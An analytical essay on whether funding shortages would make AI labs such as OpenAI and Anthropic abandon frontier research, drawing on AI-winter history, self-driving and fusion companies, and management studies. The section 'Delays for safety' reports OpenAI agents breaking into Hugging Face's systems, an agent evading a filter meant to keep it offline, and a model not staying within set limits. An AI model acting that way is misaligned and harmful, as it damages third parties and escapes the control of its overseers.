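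OpenAI also reorganised its product work, starting when money was still plentiful. In December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that he postponed work on advertising, on AI agents for shopping and health, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. He was responding to Google having caught up, and a company worried mainly about cash would probably not have delayed advertising.

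OpenAI delayed advertising only briefly before introducing it in ChatGPT in 2026, although Altman had once called it a "last resort". After six weeks, the trial's annualized revenue was $100 million, less than OpenAI burns in a day. In March the company also said it would close Sora, its video generator, and combine its chatbot, coding tool and browser in one application. The Straits Times describes this as an effort to streamline a sprawling mix of products. OpenAI announced the changes in the same weeks as the largest private funding round on record, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation for them. A shortage of chips might be a better one.

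The best evidence of how OpenAI responded to the autumn squeeze is its forecast for 2027. It expects revenue to triple, from $35 billion to $105 billion, and cash burn to fall only slightly. Adding the two gives a rough figure for total spending:

2026: $35 billion + $45 billion = $80 billion

2027: $105 billion + $40 billion = $145 billion

In late 2026, OpenAI was telling investors that it planned to spend about 80 per cent more the following year, while it was struggling to raise $20 billion. Nor has it narrowed its ambitions much. Exame reports that OpenAI's strategy still includes robotics and chips, which the company presents as long-term bets that need heavy investment at the start. A company preparing to retreat would have little reason to forecast so much spending, although a forecast meant to attract investors may overestimate revenue.

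These totals don't show whether OpenAI has cut particular kinds of work since October. A company can spend more overall and still shrink its safety teams, freeze hiring in long-range research or move researchers to products. News coverage of the funding round is mostly about investors and valuations, so it might not mention such changes. These would also be the easiest cuts to make quietly, because OpenAI does not publish how it divides staff or compute between research and products.

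### Delays for safety

OpenAI paused some training in 2026, but gave safety as the reason. In July a large group of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September an agent in another training run got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models.

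Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its best model. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI had set for it.

There are good reasons to believe OpenAI's explanation. The August pauses came before investors cooled on AI, and they followed a specific and embarrassing incident. In September OpenAI was still hoping to raise $30 billion at a higher valuation, and cancelling the release of its next model was unlikely to attract that money. If anything, the cancellation may have made financing harder, because a company with no new model to sell has less to show investors.

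Anthropic's delay is clearer evidence that labs slow down for reasons other than money. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. He said he wanted time to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment and related projects.

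Anthropic cannot have done this because it was short of money, since it had just raised more than $100 billion. If OpenAI had done the same thing that month, many people would have concluded that it was running out of money.

Amodei called the delay substantial, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He said he would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. If that is right, six weeks now brings about as much progress as twelve weeks did then. In October Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, but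 the company has since delayed training by a few weeks.

The delay probably did Anthropic little harm, though. Its prospectus states that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it has, so it could serve them with many of the chips that would have trained the new model. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. They may have risen for other reasons, but investors clearly weren't panicking about the new model. A lab with five months of cash and a competitor about to overtake it would find the same delay much harder to justify.

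### What dearer money cost OpenAI

OpenAI was in a funding crunch by the definition given at the start, but the terms it got were generous by ordinary standards. Its valuation of $1.25 trillion was 47 per cent higher than in March.

The cut in valuation cost OpenAI's existing owners very little. To raise $20 billion, the company would have had to sell about 1.4 per cent of itself at $1.4 trillion, and has to sell 1.6 per cent at $1.25 trillion. Even at March's valuation of $852 billion, the full $30 billion would have taken only about 3.5 per cent. Investors might not have supplied that much at any price, but OpenAI seems to have preferred raising less to testing whether they would. A lower price would have annoyed investors who bought in March, made the company's shares look less promising to its staff, and set a worse precedent for the listing. A lab about to stop its training runs for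 lack of money would hardly have worried about these effects.

OpenAI still had other ways to raise money, though each had drawbacks. It could borrow, but without a credit rating it would pay more interest. It was working with banks to reach wealthy individuals and small investors, who had already put in more than $3 billion in March. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a report that investors from the United Arab Emirates might pair an investment with a deal to supply computing capacity. OpenAI could also list at a lower valuation, and two investors told the Financial Times it might have to unless the mood improved.

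OpenAI will face a harder test in 2027 if its revenue falls short of its forecast. If revenue doubled to $70 billion instead of tripling, and the company still spent $145 billion, it would burn $75 billion that year, and a $20 billion round would last just over three months. It would have to raise $35 billion more than it now plans to, the same amount Amazon is holding back, or spend less on compute.

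## Earlier AI downturns and mission-founded organisations in other fields

OpenAI's financing trouble in late 2026 is too recent to show how it will end, but older cases have known outcomes. The most useful parallels are fields and organisations that had a distant technical or social aim and then lost much of their funding. These include AI research in the 1970s and again after 1987, the self-driving car companies Argo AI and Cruise, and the fusion company General Fusion. Waymo is a useful contrast to Argo AI and Cruise because its owner kept funding it. Investors also pressed Etsy and Danone to put profit ahead of a stated social purpose, though neither had run out of money.

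These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so persistence probably looks more common here than it really is.

### The Lighthill report and the 1970s

In the 1960s, a large grant from the Science Research Council helped to establish Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, which was Britain's most important centre for AI research. By the early 1970s the council was worried that British AI wasn't delivering what researchers had promised, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). The Edinburgh researchers were also quarrelling, partly over access to computers. The council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review the field. Lighthill described his report, *Artificial Intelligence*, as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers.

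Lighthill favoured research into how the brain works and practical work on industrial automation. He opposed funding attempts to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence, the part of the field closest to what labs now call AGI.

Lighthill's report was less independent than it looked. McCarthy, in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, wrote that it was meant to help the council decide on requests for AI funding. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), goes further and writes that the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Michie's lab. If Haigh is right, the council had lost patience before it received Lighthill's report.

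Serious AI research then continued at only a few British universities. In 1983 the government began funding AI research again through Alvey, a £350 million computing programme, because it feared Japanese competition.

American researchers had a richer sponsor in ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency (later renamed DARPA), which had asked for little in return. About a third of one $2.3 million annual computing budget at MIT went to AI with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). From 1969 Congress restricted the military to funding research of direct use to it, and after Lighthill's report a panel of American experts raised some of the same doubts. DARPA moved money out of robotics. Its grants to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, but researchers there had to write more interim reports and show more tangible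 results.

Peter Hart stayed in AI by taking narrower work after the agency's money ran out for the mobile robot he had worked on at the Stanford Research Institute. He became known for a program that helped geologists find metal deposits, then ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger, and in 1983 co-founded a company that built similar programs for businesses.

In 1971 DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to a speech-recognition programme, and intended to continue for another five. A system from Carnegie Mellon came close to the target of recognising 1,000 words of continuous speech, and may have exceeded it. But nobody had fully settled in advance how to test the systems. Some of the agency's managers considered the programme a failure, and DARPA dropped the second five years.

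James and Janet Baker, who had worked on the programme as students, continued the work at IBM from 1975. They left when IBM seemed reluctant to sell a simple product soon, and joined an Exxon subsidiary, which gave up on speech less than three years later. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which supported itself through custom projects, government contracts and a less ambitious product that required users to pause between words. In 1997, 22 years after the Bakers left Carnegie Mellon, Dragon released a program that could transcribe continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The Bakers had kept pursuing their goal by repeatedly changing funders and, in the meantime, selling a product that was easier to build.

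Haigh doubts that there was a general slump in the 1970s. The AI group of the main American society for computer scientists grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, while the society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Membership measures interest rather than funding, and many of the newcomers may have cared more about applications than about general intelligence, but these figures are hard to reconcile with a collapse of the field. A few famous laboratories probably struggled in the 1970s while AI research spread to many more places.

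### The end of the expert-systems boom

Haigh does accept that AI research slumped after the 1980s. The preceding boom was based on expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task, such as diagnosing blood infections. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, reports that investment in expert systems was about $1 billion a year by 1985.

In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year, $1 billion programme to advance machine intelligence and use it in a pilot's assistant, a battle-management system and a self-driving army vehicle.

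Customers found expert systems expensive to maintain, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in *Communications of the ACM*. The computer maker DEC boasted that two of them saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it employed 59 technical staff to maintain its systems, which few other companies could afford. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and redirected its computing research towards numerical supercomputing.

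The National Research Council gives federal spending on AI research for the years around the peak, in millions of dollars:

| | 1984 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research, all agencies | 44.1 | 85.5 | 86 |
| Applied research, all agencies | 61.5 | 171.5 | 188 |
| Total | 105.6 | 257 | 274 |
| DARPA's basic research alone | 21.6 | 44 | 36 |

Total federal funding was still rising in 1988, but DARPA had already cut its funding for basic AI research by 18 per cent. The DARPA budget that later included this research fell 37 per cent before adjusting for inflation, from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. DARPA continued to fund applied work through a separate programme, which covered AI among other software and still received about $60 million in 1995.

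Researchers adapted to what funders would support. In 1984 Drew McDermott, a professor at Yale, described an "AI winter" in which everybody would hurriedly rename their projects, and much of this later happened. Senator recalls that proposals avoided the term AI and used labels such as "decision support" and "optimization", and that research money went to specific applications, such as image understanding, rather than general approaches. Some of this was only relabelling. A researcher with a grant for image recognition could keep a private interest in general intelligence, but the grant funded work on image recognition.

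None of the best-known expert-system companies exists today, although several lasted for years after the boom. A British firm bought Carnegie Group in 1998, and IntelliCorp didn't sell its assets until 2019. These companies never depended on reaching general intelligence, so they could continue as ordinary software and consulting businesses.

Cyc kept a much more general aim. Its founder, Doug Lenat, wanted to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading, a task he estimated at 2,000 years of human work. When the industrial consortium behind Cyc began to fall apart in 1994, the project moved to a private company, which still develops and licenses it. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but after decades of pursuing Lenat's goal, it hasn't made much progress towards it.

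Other researchers kept working on neural networks, the approach behind today's models, under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a small group led by Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped start the current boom. The slump may even have helped these researchers. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, says the loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas. It is hard to say how much sooner neural networks would have succeeded with more money, because the computers of the 1990s were also too slow.

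By the 2000s, "AI" had come to mean mostly narrow applications. The few researchers still aiming at human-level intelligence began to call their goal "artificial general intelligence" to distinguish it from this narrower work.

### Self-driving cars and their parent companies

Developers of self-driving cars face a problem much like the AI labs'. They have to spend billions of dollars on a technology that may take decades to work, and most rely on a large company to pay for it.

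Argo AI was founded in Pittsburgh in 2016 to build a complete driverless system for carmakers. Ford promised it $1 billion in 2017, and Volkswagen later invested $2.6 billion, including a subsidiary valued at $1.6 billion. By October 2022 Argo had around 2,000 employees but couldn't attract new investors. Ford and Volkswagen decided to stop funding it, and the company closed. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, and its chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off.

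Ford hired about 550 of Argo's staff to work on driver assistance, which it could sell much sooner. After losing their company and most of their team, Argo's founders started Stack AV, a driverless-truck company backed by SoftBank, in 2023.

Cruise aimed to run a robotaxi service. General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it over the next eight years. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In December 2024 GM said it would stop funding robotaxis, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. GM moved Cruise's technology and some of its engineers to driver assistance for GM cars, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

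GM made a net profit of about $6 billion that year, so it could have continued. It preferred to spend the money elsewhere.

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project to build a fully driverless car. Google and then its parent, Alphabet, paid for it alone until 2020, when outside investors joined a funding round of about $3 billion. When the industry's outlook worsened, Waymo also made cuts, laying off more than 200 people in 2023 and shelving its driverless trucks to concentrate on robotaxis. But Alphabet kept funding it, and in October 2024, less than two months before GM gave up on robotaxis, Waymo raised $5.6 billion from Alphabet and others. In February 2026 it raised another $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion.

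A parent company can thus fund a project through many years of losses, as Google also did with DeepMind. But the parent's executives can end the project with a single decision, for reasons that have little to do with its chances of success. Argo was no safer for having two large backers, because neither wanted to fund it alone.

Outside investors are only a partial safeguard. Cruise had several, including Honda, Microsoft and SoftBank, but GM bought out SoftBank's stake in 2022 and owned about 90 per cent of the company by the time GM withdrew. Waymo also attracted outside money partly because it was succeeding. It was already carrying paying passengers without a driver in several cities when investors put in the larger sums. Alphabet's patience and Waymo's technical lead both helped Waymo survive, but three companies are too few to show which mattered more.

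Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams could face the same kind of decision. Closing DeepMind would be harder for Google than ending robotaxi funding was for GM, because many Google products already use Gemini. The more likely danger for AGI research at Google is that the company would keep its researchers but move them to work it could sell sooner, as GM did with Cruise's engineers.

### General Fusion slows down

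General Fusion, a Canadian company founded in 2002, wants to build power plants that produce energy by squeezing a hot, electrically charged gas until its atoms fuse. In early 2025 it was testing this method in a new machine, LM26, but could not raise the money it needed. That May it laid off about a quarter of its staff, reduced its operations and published an open letter from its chief executive, Greg Twinney, appealing for investors.

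General Fusion's existing backers put in $22 million in August, enough to keep its machine running. In January 2026 the company announced plans to go public by merging with a shell company, in a deal that valued it at about $1 billion. It had accepted delay, job losses and new owners, but it still aimed to build a fusion power plant.

Persisting was easier for General Fusion because it had already built LM26, so it could save money by employing fewer people and running fewer experiments while still learning something from each one. It also had no obvious business to fall back on, whereas some other fusion companies sell magnets or medical equipment. OpenAI could stop pursuing AGI and still have hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, so General Fusion's persistence is weak evidence that an AI lab would persist too.

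### Etsy and Danone under investor pressure

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, wanted to show that a business could treat sellers, staff and the environment well. It was a certified B Corp, a label that the non-profit B Lab gives to companies that meet its social and environmental standards. Etsy went public in 2015 at $16 a share, but by the spring of 2017 its shares traded well below that price and the company was losing money. A hedge fund demanded changes, and private equity investors bought stakes.

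In May 2017 Etsy's board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman. Over the next two months the company cut more than a fifth of its workforce. It also broke up the team responsible for its social and environmental programmes. That November it chose to let its B Lab certification lapse, because B Lab would have required it to become a public benefit corporation. That would have made the outside check on its purpose legally binding. Etsy kept its marketplace and some environmental commitments. Its shares nearly doubled between May and the end of the year.

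Danone, the French food company, wrote its purpose into its legal documents. In June 2020 its shareholders voted by about 99 per cent to make it a *société à mission*, a French counterpart to a public benefit corporation, with the aim of bringing health through food to as many people as possible. Its chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, was a prominent advocate of this kind of company. The pandemic hurt Danone's sales of bottled water, and its shares fell by more than a quarter that year.

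Faber responded with a plan to cut up to 2,000 jobs. Investors, including the small activist fund Bluebell Capital and the larger Artisan Partners, still wanted new leadership, and in March 2021 the board removed him. Danone kept its legal status and its stated purpose, but the purpose had not prevented the planned job cuts or protected Faber, the person most committed to it.

Danone's shareholders could pressure the board because they elect it. Outside shareholders at Anthropic and OpenAI don't elect the board, so both labs have much stronger formal protection than Etsy or Danone had, at least until they need a rescue.

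The social purposes of Etsy and Danone also resemble the "for the benefit of humanity" part of the labs' missions more than the pursuit of AGI. Etsy's investors wanted to cut spending that brought in little. Some investors in AI labs are paying for the chance of AGI, so they may want a lab to keep that goal and cut safety research or charitable work. Etsy's history suggests that labs might cut those activities, but it is much less informative about whether they would stop training frontier models.

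### What the cases have in common

| Case | Aim | Shock | Response | What became of the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the 1970s | General machine intelligence | Britain cut support; the US military wanted practical results | Narrower work and new sponsors | Fewer places pursued it |
| AI after 1987 | Useful expert systems; more general intelligence for some | Customers lost interest; DARPA cut basic research | New labels and specific applications | Small projects kept the general aim |
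| Argo AI | Driverless cars | Ford and Volkswagen stopped paying | Closed | Founders moved to driverless trucks |
| Cruise | Robotaxis | GM stopped paying | Merged into GM | GM switched to driver assistance |
| Waymo | Driverless cars | None on the same scale | Dropped trucks and raised outside money | Kept |
| General Fusion | Fusion power | Could not raise enough money | Cut a quarter of its staff | Kept, at a slower pace |
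| Etsy | A marketplace with social and environmental goals | Investors wanted higher profits | New chief executive, job cuts | Kept in part, without certification |
| Danone | Health through food | Investors wanted better results | Removed its chief executive | Kept in its legal documents |

Technical staff often wanted to continue after their funders had lost interest. The Bakers, Lenat and Argo's founders all found ways to continue, usually with less money or a narrower product, while their former sponsors dropped the work or turned to nearer-term projects. This matches what happened at Character.AI and the other start-ups whose founders left for larger companies in 2024. A founder-controlled AI lab should therefore be more likely to keep its goal than one whose owner has other priorities, at least until the money runs out.

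### How far the comparison with AI labs holds

Today's labs have something to sell, and this is their biggest advantage over earlier AI researchers. Haigh suggests in Communications of the ACM that early AI was so vulnerable to the whims of government agencies perhaps mainly because it lacked technology with clear commercial potential. The US government spent $274 million on AI research in 1988. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in that much from customers in a day and a half, and the inflation-adjusted equivalent in less than a week.

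Expert-system companies also had customers, however, and lost them when the systems were no longer worth the cost of upkeep. Revenue protects a lab only while customers think the product is worth its price. The labs do have one advantage, which is that a language model is a general product. Better rules for configuring DEC's computers were no use in medicine, but a better language model may help with both, and may also be a step towards AGI. A lab that cut back to what sells would therefore keep more of its AGI research than an expert-system company could have.

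But labs have far larger fixed commitments than any of the organisations in the table. A university laboratory that lost a grant in 1975 could hire fewer students and share a computer. When Anthropic listed, the compute payments it owed within a year were slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. A lab with similar contracts and little cash could not follow General Fusion's example of laying off a quarter of its staff, because the savings would cover only a small part of what it owed.

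A lab also can't easily put its equipment aside and wait. AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* points out, while the optical fibre left over from the dot-com crash stayed useful for decades. Lenat could keep adding rules to Cyc through the 1990s on a modest budget, but a frontier lab that stopped buying chips for three years would probably no longer be a frontier lab, even if its researchers' views hadn't changed.

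For the same reason, small grants are unlikely to sustain frontier research through a slump as they did neural network research. A professor with a few graduate students could work close to the frontier in 1995. Today a small group could still find better training methods or study models that others have released, and might keep working towards AGI for decades, but it could not pay for a frontier training run.

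Parent companies may also have less cash to spare than their profits suggest. By June 2025, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were spending 60 per cent of their operating cash flow on capital investment, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. GM saved a little over $1 billion a year by ending Cruise. Executives at a technology company could save tens of billions by cutting AI infrastructure, so they would be much more tempted to do so in a bad year, although they would also be giving up a much larger business.

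The best parallel depends on why funding tightens. DARPA and the British research council had come to doubt the technology, and both moved funding towards nearer-term applications. General Fusion's backers still believed in fusion enough to pay for a slower version of the plan. If investors stop believing that larger models will lead to AGI, the labs will probably face the same kind of pressure towards narrower work that AI researchers faced in the 1970s and 1990s. If investors still want AGI but can't fund it as quickly, delay is more likely.

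## Research on organisations and research budgets when money runs short

Company histories can't show how often a shortage of money makes managers drop ambitious research. Management scholars and economists have studied ordinary firms in much larger numbers, and some have found ways to separate the effect of money from the effect of poor prospects. Their results suggest that firms use cash reserves to protect research spending, and that novel, risky projects suffer more than routine ones when money is tight. Theories are less settled on whether pressure makes managers cautious or stubborn, which matters a good deal for a lab whose founders believe in AGI.

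### Threat rigidity

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) proposed that individuals, groups and organisations react to threats in similar ways, taking in less information and concentrating control among fewer people. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* describes the result as a push towards the organisation's "well-learned, dominant response". For example, a shop that has always answered falling sales with lower prices would cut prices again, even if customers had left because of poor service.

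At an AI lab, the theory implies that a small group around the chief executive would take over decisions about compute, cancel side projects and concentrate on what the lab already does best. It is hard to predict what that would be, since OpenAI, for example, has years of practice both at training larger models and at selling access to them. If its managers fell back on training larger models, the lab would keep its goal but close the teams looking for other routes to AGI. That would be a poor choice if investors had left because they no longer believed in larger models.

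The evidence for threat rigidity is fairly thin. The 1981 paper only reviewed existing studies. Amabile and Conti (1999) later surveyed staff at a large high-technology firm before, during and after a round of job cuts. Creativity, and most of the working conditions that support it, declined during the cuts and recovered modestly afterwards. But the study covered one firm and had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of feeling threatened and losing colleagues. DeBode and Mazzei (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, reviewed the later literature and concluded that researchers still need to work out which threats produce rigidity and in what circumstances.

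Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that the theory's creators thought rigidity could be useful. A lab that knows how to serve customers cheaply might survive a short slump by doing little else.

### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is people's tendency to put more into a failing project because they chose it. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested this on 240 business students who played a company executive. About half chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research, while the rest read that somebody else had chosen. All the students then saw either good or bad results for the chosen division over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

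Students who had made the first choice themselves and then saw bad results gave the same division 64.8 per cent of the new money, or about $13 million. Those who saw good results gave it 46 per cent, or $9.2 million. Staw attributed the difference to people investing more to justify their earlier decision.

If founders behave the same way, they would respond to a disappointing model by asking for a larger training run, while a new chief executive would find it easier to stop. Character.AI gave up on AGI after its founders left, which fits this pattern, although by then it couldn't afford frontier training anyway.

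Staw's experiment became one of the best known in management research. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis, combined the results of more than 160 studies to compare the proposed causes of escalation. It found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more. But a meta-analysis can exaggerate an effect if researchers tend to publish positive results, and attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have often failed.

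Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, adapted Staw's case to advertising and product design and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. On average, students reinvested 54.1 per cent after bad news and 55.2 per cent after good news. Bad news led to more reinvestment in only two of the seven comparisons, and neither difference was statistically significant. Armstrong and his co-authors argue that Staw's students lacked the information to tell which division was the better investment, so backing the weaker one wasn't necessarily irrational. Similarly, an AI lab's managers may reasonably think that a disappointing model needed more compute.

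Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave Staw's own case, translated into Polish, to 365 participants. Participants gave more money to successful projects, and it made no detectable difference who had made the first choice. The sample gave the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting quite a small effect. However, the researchers left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first decision in writing. That step may matter for founders, who regularly justify their decisions in public.

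Other tests found some effect. Schultze and colleagues (2012) showed that people responsible for a failing decision interpreted the information they found more favourably, but did not look for more favourable information. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, ran a version under the rules of experimental economics. Their subjects reacted differently to bad news when they had made the first investment and the news meant a financial loss. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin, 2025) reports partial support for Staw's result.

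Students dividing imaginary money are a poor stand-in for experienced managers. When Garland, Sandefur and Rogers (1990) asked geologists about an oil-drilling venture, the geologists were less willing to pay for another well the more dry wells the venture had already drilled, which is the opposite of escalation. They may have taken the dry wells as evidence that the next would be dry too. McCain (1986) found that students escalated at first but later cut back, and escalated less when they had other investments to choose from.

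Evidence from working organisations is closer to Staw's view. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) found that banks reduced escalation in commercial lending by monitoring lenders more closely or replacing them, but some lenders refused to downgrade risky borrowers to avoid the intervention. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon) also found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone who had not made the first.

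Founders probably persist longer than outsiders would, but by less than Staw's original figures suggest, and repeated failures can change their minds. They also need money to persist. Staw gave his students the $20 million, but a lab that is short of money has to raise it from others. Existing investors are the most likely to put in more alongside the founders, because they also made the original decision. For example, General Fusion's rescue money in August 2025 came from its existing backers.

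### Resource dependence

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organisations adapt to whoever supplies what they need. A supplier has most influence when its resource is essential, it can freely decide who gets it, and there are few alternatives. An organisation can do what the supplier wants, or try to become less dependent by finding other suppliers, forming alliances or merging.

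The theory implies that where a lab gets its next funding matters more than its mission statement. Customers would push it towards products, and a government might push it towards national security. A chip supplier mainly wants the lab to keep buying chips, which is compatible with AGI research. An investor betting on AGI would want more of that research. A shortage would therefore change a lab's aims only if the remaining funders wanted something different from what the departing ones had wanted.

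Babina, He and colleagues (2023) provide some of the best evidence for this, though it comes from universities. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, they followed researchers at 22 American universities whose narrow fields suffered large, temporary cuts in federal funding. The cuts hit whole fields, so they had little to do with any one researcher's ability. Affected researchers published less and started fewer high-technology companies, but they patented more, and private firms more often owned the patents. Private funding replaced part of the lost money. Many of these researchers evidently continued their work but shifted it towards what companies would pay for.

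Dependence also affects who merges. Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) studied mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mergers were more common between industries that depended heavily on each other, and less common when one industry had much more power than the other. A powerful partner can already get good terms, so it has little reason to share control.

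How much a lab and its backer depend on each other helps to explain why large and small labs might get different kinds of rescue. Amazon and Anthropic depend on each other, so Amazon would have good reasons to help. Inflection needed Microsoft far more than Microsoft needed it, and got only a licence-and-hire deal. A wish to avoid merger review could also explain that deal, so it only weakly supports the theory.

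### Performance feedback

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described managers as comparing their results with a target based on the firm's past and on similar firms. When results fall short, managers search for a solution, starting close to where the problem appeared. Firms that are doing well also explore, because they have spare money for projects that are hard to justify.

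Running short of money has opposite effects on these two kinds of search. A lab that missed its revenue target would look harder for new ideas but have less spare money for speculative research. Because organisations first look for solutions close to the problem, the lab would probably try new prices, advertising or a better coding model before a new approach to intelligence.

According to the theory, a company's response also depends on its target as much as on its result. OpenAI expects its revenue to triple in 2027. If revenue only doubled, the theory predicts that OpenAI would treat this as a failure and search for remedies, even though most companies would consider it an excellent result.

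Chen and Miller (2007) tested the theory on American manufacturing firms over about two decades, measuring research spending as a share of sales. Firms below their targets spent a larger share on research, but the relationship changed for firms close to bankruptcy. This share can rise even when research spending falls. If a firm's sales drop from $100 million to $80 million and it cuts research from $10 million to $9 million, the share rises from 10 per cent to 11.25 per cent.

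James March and Zur Shapira had earlier suggested that bankruptcy would make a difference because managers usually focus on their target but turn to survival when failure is near. A gamble that seemed worthwhile a year earlier then looks too dangerous.

Shareholders may see the same gamble differently. Suppose a lab has $5 billion left and owes $10 billion. If it stops, its creditors get $5 billion and its shareholders get nothing. If it spends everything on a training run with a 12 per cent chance of making the lab worth $50 billion, its expected value rises to $6 billion. Shareholders could expect $4.8 billion of that and creditors $1.2 billion. A board that believed these figures could go ahead under the Delaware rulings described earlier, unless a lender had gained control of the budget.

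### Cash, share sales and the research boom of the 1990s

The finance studies measure what happens to research when money becomes easier or harder to get. Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, followed 1,347 listed American high-technology firms from 1990 to 2004. Their research spending and the amount they raised by selling shares both soared in the late 1990s and then fell. The economists wanted to know how much of the boom in research spending was due to easier access to money and how much to better research opportunities.

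In simplified form, they estimated:

research this year = a × research last year + b × sales + c × cash flow + d × money from share sales + firm and industry-year effects

Dividing each amount by the firm's total assets makes large and small firms comparable. The industry-year effects remove anything that affected a whole industry in a given year, such as new opportunities on the internet. If c is 0.15, for instance, a firm that loses $100 million in cash flow spends $15 million less on research that year. It also spends somewhat less in later years, because each year's research spending affects the next year's.

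Cash flow and share sales had large effects on research at young firms, those listed for no more than 15 years, and no significant effect at mature firms. This contrast is the main reason to think money was the cause, because if cash flow had only been a sign of good opportunities, it should have predicted research at mature firms too. The economists calculated that changes in the supply of finance to young firms could explain about three-quarters of the boom in industrial research and the decline that followed.

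That figure is probably too high. A firm with an unusually good project may sell shares to pay for it, and industry-year effects can't control for differences between firms in the same industry. Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2016) also tested five popular ways of identifying firms that are short of finance, including an index based on size and age. Firms that these measures classed as constrained had no trouble borrowing when they needed to. Being young may therefore be a poor sign that a firm can't get money.

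A follow-up study is more encouraging for the labs. Brown and Petersen (2011), in *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing*, found that young firms used their cash reserves to reduce swings in research spending by about 75 per cent during the boom and bust in share sales between 1998 and 2002. Most of a typical firm's research budget goes to skilled staff, who are expensive to dismiss and hard to replace, so firms try to keep them through a bad year.

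Anthropic, with reserves of about $250 billion after its listing, could do the same for longer than almost any company in history, at least before its compute bills rise. OpenAI could probably do so for about a year. But compute takes up much more of a lab's research budget than equipment did at a software firm in 1999, so a lab could keep nearly all its researchers and still cut research deeply by giving them fewer chips.

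### Start-ups in hot and cold markets

Venture capital affects which ideas get funded as well as how many. In *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) studied more than 12,000 American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Start-ups funded in hot markets, when investors were making many deals, were more likely to go bankrupt. But among start-ups that went public, those funded in hot markets had higher valuations, more patents and more patent citations than those funded in quieter times. Investors in hot markets were apparently backing riskier ideas, not just worse ones.

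To check whether the supply of money caused this, the economists looked at money raised earlier by buyout funds, which purchase established companies. Pension funds often treat buyout funds and venture capital as one category, so when they put more into that category, start-ups get more money for reasons unrelated to their quality. The result held up, but it depends on the assumption that whatever brought money into the buyout funds didn't help innovative start-ups in some other way, such as by making them easier to sell later. The patent results cover only firms that survived long enough to go public.

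A likely reason for the pattern is that a start-up with a radical idea needs several rounds of funding before anyone can tell whether it works. An investor may like the idea but refuse to fund the first round for fear that nobody will fund the second. This risk is much greater for a new lab trying an unusual route to AGI than for a lab with a popular product.

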